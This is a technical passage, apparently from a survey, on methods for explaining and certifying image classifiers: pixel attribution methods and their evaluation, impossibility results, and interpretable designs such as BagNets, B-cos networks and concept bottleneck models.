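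For ordinary networks, size remains the main obstacle. Deng and colleagues tested their largest network, with 34,688 neurons, on only ten images, allowing three pixels to change. FocusBranch proved eight of the nine correctly classified images safe, in an average of 13 minutes each. On CIFAR-10, also with three pixels, it proved safe four of the five images without a known flip. Larger images also make the problem harder because they offer more pixels to choose from. A 227-by-227 image, the size that AlexNet takes, has 1.3 billion pairs of pixels and about 3 × 10^21 sets of five, which is more than a billion times as many sets of five as an MNIST image has. Because finding the smallest flipping change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, better coverings and tighter limits can extend the range of these programs but are unlikely to remove the difficulty for every network.

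## Methods that divide credit among pixels, and tests of them

Attribution methods assign each pixel a number for its contribution to the output, usually displayed as a heat map over the image. In a linear classifier, each number is exactly how much the output changes when that pixel is set to a reference value such as black. In a neural network, the numbers depend on the method used, and no method is a reliable substitute for changing the pixel and running the network again.

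### Credit in a linear model

To say how much a pixel contributed, we need a baseline, which is an image that stands for missing information. It is often completely black. The amount to divide among the pixels is the score of the actual image minus the score of the baseline. For a linear classifier,

credit for pixel i = weight of pixel i × (value of pixel i − baseline value of pixel i)

These credits add up to the whole difference. If we restore the pixels one at a time from the baseline, each pixel adds the same amount in any order, because its effect doesn't depend on the others.

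The choice of baseline still matters, because each baseline gives correct credits for a different change. In the earlier example, pixel 300 had a value of 0.9 and a weight difference of 1.0 between "3" and "8". It contributes 0.9 to the margin when measured from black, but −0.1 when measured from white, because turning it white would raise the margin by 0.1. Pixel 412, which is black and has a weight difference of −0.5, contributes nothing when measured from black and 0.5 when measured from white.

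When inputs interact, a method needs a rule for dividing the credit as well as a baseline. For example, min(1, x1 + x2) rises from 0 to 1 when both pixels go from a black baseline to on. Whichever pixel we switch on first produces the whole rise, and the other adds nothing.

### Four rules for networks

The simplest rule is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, applied it to the probability p that a classifier gives to a class:

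credit for pixel i = ∂p/∂xi, calculated at the actual image

A classifier that returns only labels has no useful gradient, because small changes to the input almost never alter the label, so Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth approximation to the classifier and take the gradient of the approximation. The function min(1, x1 + x2) is flat around (1, 1), so its gradient there is 0 for both pixels.

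Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the final score and pass it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose unit i has the value xi and feeds unit j through the weight wij. Its contribution is zij = xi·wij, and zj is the sum of all contributions to unit j plus a constant. The rule splits the relevance of unit j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

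Ri = sum over all units j that i feeds of (zij / zj) × Rj

The relevance of the pixels adds up to the score, except for any relevance assigned to the constants. In a linear classifier, each pixel's relevance is its value times its weight, which is its credit measured relative to a black image. The fraction can become very large when its denominator, zj, is close to zero, so Bach and colleagues also give versions that enlarge the denominator slightly or treat positive and negative contributions separately.

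Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient over a series of images between the baseline x′ and the actual image x. All the pixels move together in a straight line:

credit for pixel i = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In our example, the line passes through the points (α, α). The gradient for each pixel is 1 up to α = 1/2 and 0 after that. The average is 1/2, so each pixel gets 1/2 of the credit.

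Shapley values come from the theory of sharing costs and gains among participants. To calculate them, we restore the pixels from the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each pixel adds when its turn comes. With n pixels, this amounts to

credit for pixel i = sum over sets S of other pixels of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S and i) − F(S)]

where |S| is the number of pixels in S, and F(S) is the output when the pixels in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Two pixels have two orders. In our example, x1 adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2, and so is that of x2.

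The table compares these credits with the result of switching x1 off and running the function again. It also includes a second input, in which both pixels are 0.6.

| Method | x1 at (1, 1) | x1 at (0.6, 0.6) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change if x1 changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients from black | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much of the rise comes through x1 if both pixels brighten together? |
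| Shapley value from black | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does x1 add on average, over every order? |
| Switching x1 off | 0 | 0.4 | How far does the output fall if x1 becomes 0? |

At (0.6, 0.6), switching x1 off lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, and none of the three methods gives this drop of 0.4. The Shapley values also don't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 1), they are again 1/2 each, although switching off either pixel lowers the output to 0.

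### Choosing a rule by its properties

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that experiments can't easily separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network, so they chose a method by the properties it should have. One is completeness, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Another is that a feature should get some credit if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and gives a different output. Gradients fail this requirement. In the paper's example, 1 − relu(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but its gradient at 2 is 0.

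They also require that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't guarantee this. For inputs that are zero or positive, we can write min(1, x1 + x2) as either of these networks:

- 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2)
- relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose we use a version of the propagation rule that counts only positive contributions. At (1, 1), the hidden unit in the first network is 0 and the whole output comes from the constant 1, so both pixels get 0. In the second network, the only positive contribution comes from relu(x1 + x2), so each pixel gets 1/2.

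Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, because training could end with either set of weights for reasons unrelated to the task. They are right if we want to know how the output depends on the pixels. But someone tracing how an effect passes through a particular network may need an answer that differs between the two sets of weights.

Both integrated gradients and Shapley values, which average over many paths, meet the requirements set by Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated gradients are the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The two methods disagree about min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result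 is "somewhat subjective", but they also argue that integrated gradients take less computation. Integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whereas just one of the Shapley paths, which changes one pixel at a time, takes 10,000 runs of the network for a 100-by-100 image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that mathematicians have since derived integrated gradients from several other sets of requirements. These derivations strengthen the case for the method, but each assumes what kind of method to consider and which path to follow.

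### Searching for a small set of pixels that keeps the label

ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the classifier's label when a preset value replaces all the other pixels. It needs only the labels that the classifier outputs.

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask the rectangles in every combination and run the classifier on each result.
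3. Score each rectangle by its responsibility for the label, which is higher if it becomes decisive after fewer others disappear.
4. Divide the important rectangles into four again, and continue until they contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same score. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one visible while dividing the other.
5. Repeat all this from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores to rank the pixels.
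6. Start with a fully masked image and restore pixels from the top of the ranking until the original label returns.

The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, but the final set may be larger than necessary. An image can also have more than one such set. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre was enough by itself, and so was the front tyre with a sliver of the rear one.

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three networks and four collections of images: ImageNet, Pascal VOC2012, ECSSD (complex scenes with human-drawn outlines), and ImageNet photographs they had partly covered with patches. They compared it with other tools by applying ReX's last step to each tool's ranking and measuring how much of the image it had to restore. The table gives average results for ImageNet. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, LIME fits a simple model to masked copies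 of the image, RISE averages over random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNext | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

Chockler and colleagues report that their explanations average 3% to 5% of the image. That fits the two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNext, but on the vision transformer (ViT) the averages for the four collections ranged from 14% to 22%. The size comparison also favours ReX, because it is designed to find small sufficient sets and the other tools were designed for other purposes. On the share of the explanation that lies inside the human-drawn outline, ReX scored 62% for ResNet50 on ECSSD, slightly below Grad-CAM at 67%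 and LIME at 65%.

These sets only have to work with one masking value, so they are not sufficient reasons in the earlier sense. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), either pixel alone keeps the output at 1 if masking sets the other to 0. If masking sets pixels to 1, the fully masked image already has the output 1, so the explanation is the empty set. Chockler and colleagues fixed the masking value in advance and did not compare alternatives, so we don't know how much the sets would change with another value. They considered requiring the label to stay the same for every possible value of the other pixels, but judged that this gives much less intuitive explanations.

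### Heat maps that change too little or too much

A heat map can look convincing just because it follows the edges of an object, which a program could find without any trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, one layer after another starting from the output, and recomputing the heat map. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, hardly changed when the upper layers became random.

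Later work questioned how much this test can establish. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of the results might come from the choice of tasks rather than the methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out that units with large values tend to keep a strong influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized, so an accurate map should change only partly. They also showed that maps of pure noise can do very well on the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), by Hedström and colleagues, proposed fixing the test by averaging out the noise in the maps and by measuring how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random. A map that doesn't depend on the weights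 is a bad sign, but a method whose maps change more isn't necessarily better.

Maps can also be too sensitive to slight changes in the image, which randomised smoothing can limit. As *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) explains, the technique originally protected labels through a vote like the one described earlier, but over noisy copies of an image instead of partly hidden ones. No change below a certain total size can then alter the label. Earlier guarantees for maps covered only the overall similarity between two maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends them to individual pixels by first marking each pixel as "important" or "not important" and then taking a vote over noisy copies. This proves that a pixel's marking is stable, but not that it is correct about the network.

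Retraining can change a map as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a four-line, computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two networks are equally accurate, but one relies more on the first of two neighbouring pixels and the other relies more on the second. A single ranking that orders every pair of features must be wrong about one of the networks. This is a serious problem for finding out which pixels matter for a task in general, but it doesn't rule out an accurate ranking for one particular network.

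### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

If a ranking is accurate, altering the top-ranked pixels should lower the score quickly. Bach and colleagues tried this on a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, so they could flip each pixel to the other color without choosing a masking value. On about 1,000 threes and 1,000 fours, the score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance, and very slowly when they flipped those with relevance close to zero.

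In images of digits, some of the most relevant pixels were blank. Flipping the blank pixels around a "3" turned it into an "8", because the gaps on the left distinguish the two digits. Bach and colleagues therefore refused to judge a heat map by how well it matches the object's outline. Chockler and colleagues do use outlines as one measure, arguing that outlines match human intuition. But if a network recognises boats partly by the water, this measure would penalise an accurate map for including the water.

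Researchers now commonly use two versions of the test. In the deletion version, they remove pixels starting from the top of the ranking and record how fast the score falls. In the insertion version, they start from a masked image and record how fast the score rises as they restore the pixels. They summarize each result as the area under a curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion if the ranking is good.

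In the experiments by Chockler and colleagues on ResNet50 and ImageNet, the insertion and deletion tests ranked the tools differently. GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, ranked first of the nine tools for deletion (0.10) but sixth for insertion (0.65). Grad-CAM ranked second for insertion (1.01) and last for deletion (0.41). ReX ranked first for insertion (1.11) and sixth for deletion (0.34). An area can exceed 1 because the calculation divides by the full image's score, and a partly masked image sometimes scores higher.

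Chockler and colleagues blame the deletion version. Their starfish image contains four separate sets of pixels, each enough for the label. The score stays high until deletion has damaged all four, so an accurate map gets a poor result. The function min(1, x1 + x2) has the same property, since deleting the first pixel leaves the output at 1. Their argument is convincing for images with several sufficient sets, though they also have a reason to prefer insertion, because ReX does worse on deletion. But insertion can reward a ranking that finds one sufficient set and ignores the rest.

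### Masked images that resemble nothing in the training data

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection to deletion tests. The score may fall because the altered image is unlike anything the network saw in training, rather than because the missing pixels mattered. They consider this less of a problem for linear models, where removing one feature can't cause strange interactions. The same objection applies to any method that masks pixels, including ReX and Shapley values. It also partly applies to integrated gradients, which use darkened copies of the image that may be rare in the training data too.

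Changing the masking value doesn't solve the problem for every image. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box may hide a flower well, but it doesn't hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Chockler and colleagues reply that a masked image is still a valid input, but this doesn't show that the network relies on the same pixels in ordinary photographs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, then trained a new network on the result and measured its accuracy. Retraining was meant to ensure that the network was used to images with missing pixels. By this test, gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking at finding important pixels. With 90% of pixels deleted at random, retrained networks still classified more than 60%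 of ImageNet images correctly.

However, the retrained network differs from the one that produced the heat map. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only the first, deleting the first does not lower accuracy after retraining, because the new network can learn to use the second. The test shows which pixels contain information that the others lack, so a method can fail it and still describe the original network correctly.

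### Changing a whole property of the image

Another response is to make changes that look realistic. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an image-editing model to alter a property such as the colour of a dog's fur. They give it a text instruction and gradually increase the strength of the edit, which produces a series of pictures from light fur to dark. They run the classifier on each picture and estimate how fast its output changes at each step. The average size of these rates is the property's score:

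score = average of |rate of change of the output| over all steps

To check that the changes are not just noise, they shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the results with the original score.

They trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary pictures, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. When they darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased networks changed their answers, while the ordinary network still returned "dog". Darkening the background changed no answers. But the scores for fur colour were similar, at 0.0099 for the ordinary network and about 0.011 for the other two, so for this dog the changed answers were more informative than the scores. The difference in scores was clearer when averaged over all the dark cats in the test set, at 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased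 ones.

Penzel and Denzler then tested how well their score and six attribution methods indicated whether an edit would change the label. For the attribution methods, they measured how much the edit changed the heat map. They also ran the test on networks that classify skin lesions, adding coloured patches like those in many pictures of healthy moles.

| Networks | Property score | Best attribution method |
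|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, ordinary | 86% | 85% |
| Cats and dogs, dark cats in training | 84% | 68% |
| Cats and dogs, dark dogs in training | 82% | 67% |
| Skin lesions, four designs | 93% to 96% | 78% to 80% |

This is a large advantage on the biased networks, but some of it comes from the design of the test. The property score uses the network's outputs on the edited pictures, and the task is to say whether those same outputs cross a threshold. The heat maps contain that information only indirectly. Penzel and Denzler present their method as a complement to heat maps.

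Their method tests the effect of a change to the scene, such as darker fur, by changing thousands of pixels at once, so it doesn't show which of those pixels caused the effect. The user also has to think of the property first, and the editing model may alter something else by mistake. People can check the pictures for such errors more easily than they could check a list of pixel values.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

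In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two conclusions people often draw from attributions are unsafe for a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard software for estimating Shapley values. The first is that brightening a pixel with positive credit will raise the score, and the second is that changing a pixel with no credit will have no effect.

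The credit a pixel receives may not show how the output would respond to a small change in that pixel, even in a model with only one pixel. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 0.5. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 0.5 at the actual value, and keeps rising. Model B's output also starts at 0, but climbs to 0.8 when the pixel is at 0.3, then falls, passing through 0.5 at the actual value. Both outputs differ from the baseline output by 0.5, so any complete method, meaning one whose credits sum to that difference, gives the pixel a credit of 0.5 in both models. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

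The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's credit depends only on its own function. Suppose a user has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the actual image, using only the attribution. The user's specificity is the guaranteed chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and the sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

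specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives a total of exactly 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem requires that the baseline lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about, and that the family of possible models be flexible enough to behave one way near the image and another way further off. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they don't use the baseline, and they are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

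This is a worst-case result, like the hardness proofs discussed earlier. Attributions will mislead the user on some networks, but training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. In the images, they sampled ten pixels and moved each one's value up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They then tested whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output and which pixels had an unusually large effect.

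SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but all five methods were close to guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simpler, so that a local slope is more informative about them. The image experiments covered only small convolutional networks and single pixels, so they do not show whether a heat map can predict the effect of changing a larger region.

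Their alternative is to run the model many times. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing the pixel values of a ten-pixel watermark by 5% can move a network's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a network this sensitive more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change together, so this approach soon becomes impractical for larger regions. For one specified change, a single extra forward pass gives its exact effect.

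## Image classifiers designed so that contributions can be read off

A designer can build an image classifier so that part of its calculation is a sum that people can read, instead of using an attribution method to divide credit in a network built for accuracy. BagNets add up evidence from small patches of the image, concept bottleneck models add up evidence from named concepts such as wing colour, and B-cos networks express each score as a sum over the pixels. The loss in accuracy ranges from zero to more than ten percentage points. In all three designs, a deep network still does the rest of the calculation, so we have to run it again to find the exact effect of a pixel change.

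### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed the convolutional network ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which cover a single position. The effect of a pixel therefore spreads much less from layer to layer, and each position in the last layer depends on only one small square patch of the image. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into evidence for every label, and the network averages this evidence:

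score for a label = average, over all patches, of the evidence for that label

The step from patches to label is as easy to read as a linear classifier, but a deep network still computes the evidence from the pixels of each patch. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the label, so in Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

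A pixel can affect only the patches that contain it, and *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the maximum number. If patches are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, an altered square p pixels wide touches at most (p + r − 1)/s patches in each direction, rounded up. Neighbouring patches in a BagNet start 8 pixels apart. For one pixel and 33-by-33 patches, the formula gives 33/8, which rounds up to 5, so the pixel lies in at most 5 × 5 = 25 patches. In each direction, only one pixel position in eight lies in 5 patches and the rest lie in 4, so about three-quarters of the pixels not near the image's edges lie in exactly 4 × 4 = 16 patches.

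A 224-by-224 image has 24 × 24 = 576 patches of this size if the network adds no padding at the edges. A typical pixel lies in 16 of them, so changing it leaves the other 560 terms in the average the same. To raise a label's score by 1, the change would have to raise the evidence in those 16 patches by 36 on average. In an ordinary ResNet-50, each position in the last layer depends on a region 483 pixels wide, wider than the whole image, so one pixel can affect every position.

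The design also limits which pixels can interact. If two changes are more than a patch width apart, no patch contains both, so their joint effect on a score is exactly the sum of their separate effects. With 33-pixel patches, a pixel can share a patch with at most 4,224 of the other 50,175 pixels in the image. Within a patch, pixels can interact in any way the deep network allows.

Smaller patches make a change easier to trace but reduce accuracy. The table gives ImageNet results from berenslab's *BagNets v2*, a retrained version of the networks. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the five with the highest scores.

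| Patch width in pixels | Patches containing a typical pixel | Most patches containing one pixel | Accuracy | Right label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| 17 | 4 | 9 | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| 33 | 16 | 25 | 65.5% | 86.3% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 with standard training reaches 76.1% accuracy, more than ten points above the best BagNet. It is also faster, processing about 570 images per second compared with BagNet's 155.

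Part of the gap may come from the interactions that BagNets exclude. Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary networks by masking image parts separately and together, to see whether the effects added up. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, but interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. Vision transformers pose a further problem for this design because they repeatedly mix information across the whole image (*SAP-ViT*, 2026).

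The readable step is still useful for finding faults. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches with the most evidence for each label, and found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. A BagNet also misclassified an image of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the most evidence for that label showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

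Small patches also make some proofs much easier. In a plain average, one patch with enormous evidence can outweigh all the others, so Xiang and colleagues replaced the average with a sum that leaves out suspicious patches. For each label, their program sets negative evidence to zero, finds the block of neighbouring patches with the most evidence for that label, and adds up the evidence outside that block. This removes extreme evidence that comes from an altered square. To prove an image safe, the program checks, for every possible position of the square, that the correct label would still win if it lost all the evidence the square could affect, plus one more block.

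With 17-pixel patches, Xiang and colleagues proved that 32.3% of ImageNet test images keep their correct label under any change within a square covering 1% of the image (about 22 by 22 pixels), which includes every single-pixel change. The modified classifier labelled 55.1% of unaltered images correctly. For a square covering 3% of the image, the proved share fell to 19.7%. The few-pixel proofs described earlier were for much smaller images, but they allowed the changed pixels to be anywhere instead of within one square.

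### Exact sums that change with the image

B-cos networks keep the full reach of an ordinary network and change what each unit computes. In Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, each unit multiplies the usual weighted sum of its inputs by a measure of how well the input matches the weights:

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

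Here w is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. The cosine is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they are at right angles. B is usually 2. A unit can give a large output only if its weights resemble its input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task.

For any given image, the cosines are just numbers. We can multiply them into the weights, which turns each layer into a table of weights for that image, and then multiply the layers together:

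scores = W(x) · x

W(x) has one weight for every combination of input value and label, as in a linear classifier. The network adds no constants, so the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the score. Böhle and colleagues removed the constants because, in some networks, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the two highest scores. Their vision transformers are an exception because they add position information that the sum over pixels leaves out.

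This sum doesn't predict the effect of a change because of the x in brackets. Take one unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and pixel values (0.6, 0.8). The input matches the weights perfectly, so the output is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If we set the second pixel to 0, the output falls to 0.216, not to the 0.36 we get by subtracting that pixel's contribution of 0.64. The input no longer matches the weights, so the cosine drops to 0.6 and the output is 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.216. The new sum is also exact, but the first pixel now contributes 0.216 instead of 0.36, although its value hasn't changed.

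W(x) doesn't always give the effect of a change, even a tiny one. After the change, the second pixel's weight in W(x) is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. But a slight increase in that pixel raises the output at a rate of 0.96, twice as fast, because it also improves the match. In a ReLU network, the corresponding weights are the gradient, which gives the correct effect for small enough changes.

B-cos networks take six values per pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue, and 1 minus each amount) so that dark pixels can contribute as well as bright ones. No colour makes all six values zero, so a pixel's contribution is not the effect of changing it to black or any other colour.

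The sums locate objects well. Böhle and colleagues arranged nine images with different labels in a grid and measured how much of the positive credit for each label fell on the image with that label. The sums from the B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50. This is good evidence that the contributions point to the right region, but the test doesn't measure whether they predict the effect of changing a pixel.

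Designers had to train B-cos networks from scratch until Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) showed in *B-cosification* how to convert an existing network. They removed its constants, set B to 2 and trained it further. The table gives some of their ImageNet results.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
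| ResNet-50, longer training of the ordinary network | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Large vision transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Converted networks beat the originals in five of the twelve cases that Arya and colleagues tested. Some of that gain may come from the extra training. The 3.6-point gap in the third row also comes partly from training, since Böhle and colleagues reached 79.5% by training a B-cos ResNet-50 for longer. Their B-cos versions of ConvNext were 4.4 to 5.0 points less accurate than the originals, which they attribute to a training procedure that others had tuned for ConvNext.

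Later papers apply the same idea to language models (*B-cos LM*, 2025), image generators (*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, 2025) and networks that process graphs (*B-cos GNNs*, 2026).

### Named concepts between the pixels and the label

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts, and the pixels can affect the label only through them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to identify 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The last step is a single linear layer:

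score for a species = constant + w1·c1 + w2·c2 + … + w112·c112

Each c is the predicted score for one concept. Suppose "black wings" has a weight 2.0 higher for "crow" than for the closest rival. If the "black wings" score falls by 0.7 and the other concept scores stay the same, crow's margin over that rival falls by 1.4. Anyone can do this calculation by hand, and a bird expert who sees that the model got the wings wrong can correct the score and recalculate the label.

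The concept scores come from Inception-v3, a deep convolutional network. Changing one pixel can alter all 112 scores at once, and we have to run the whole network to find out by how much. We can then trace exactly how the new scores changed the label, but not how the pixel changed the scores. Koh and colleagues also built a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs. That model uses a small three-layer network to get from concepts to grade, so even this step takes more than one multiplication per concept.

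The table compares three ways of training. The independent method trains the two parts separately, the sequential method trains the last step on the predicted concepts, and the joint method trains both parts together. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Model | Wrong bird species | Typical error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
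| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |

On x-rays, using readable concepts did not make predictions worse. On birds, the joint model lost 2.4 points of accuracy and the others lost more than six. The joint model does better partly because training can adjust the concept scores to help with the final label, which makes it harder to know what those scores mean.

The bird concepts have another weakness. Koh and colleagues gave every training image of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, so a crow is labelled as having black wings even in a photo where a branch hides them. A network could therefore get "black wings" right by recognising a crow's beak. Recolouring the wings might then leave the network's "black wings" score unchanged, while altering the beak might change it.

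### Information that leaks through concept scores

A concept score is a number with many digits, and the network can use them to encode information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". The arithmetic of the last step is still exact, but a person who reads that "young" raised the score for "male" is misled about why.

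Good accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, so researchers test for it with tasks in which the concepts give no information about the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used two artificial datasets of this kind. A model with ordinary "soft" scores still classified the images with high accuracy, which it could do only through leakage. When the researchers rounded each score to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

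*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test from November 2026. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains each model and measures how well it still predicts the image's class. Label-free concept models, which don't need people to label the concepts in each image, leaked strongly. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

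Rounding is the simplest repair. It also makes tracing easier, because a pixel change can then affect the label only if it pushes a concept across its threshold, as in a decision tree. But rounding discards the model's uncertainty about each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of that uncertainty by repeating the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and rounding each time. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may persist even after rounding, and recommends training that directly reduces the information concepts share. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses a related principle, that each concept's representation should contain all the information about that concept and nothing else.

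Other repairs raise accuracy by weakening the bottleneck. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves more room for leakage. A side channel lets the last step use the image as well as the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists side channels among the proposed remedies for leakage, since the concepts no longer have to carry the extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats them as a direct route for leakage. The second view is better for tracing, because a side channel lets a pixel change the label without changing any concept.

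A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. Leakage is how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept model, 0.10 for concept embeddings, 0.11 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model's score was so low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run of each model.

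### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and gives computer vision as one area where this could work. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and says that most people never try to build an alternative. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises this position as the claim that interpretable models can generally be as accurate as opaque ones, but only with additional specialist work.

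Image classifiers designed to be interpretable can perform as well as ordinary ones. The x-ray concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network, and several B-cos networks match their originals. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a November 2026 survey of medical imaging, covers networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples. Several studies found that these networks match opaque ones on the studies' own benchmarks, but their design and training are more complicated. Brendel and Bethge object that two image parts can be close together in a network's internal representation without looking alike to a person.

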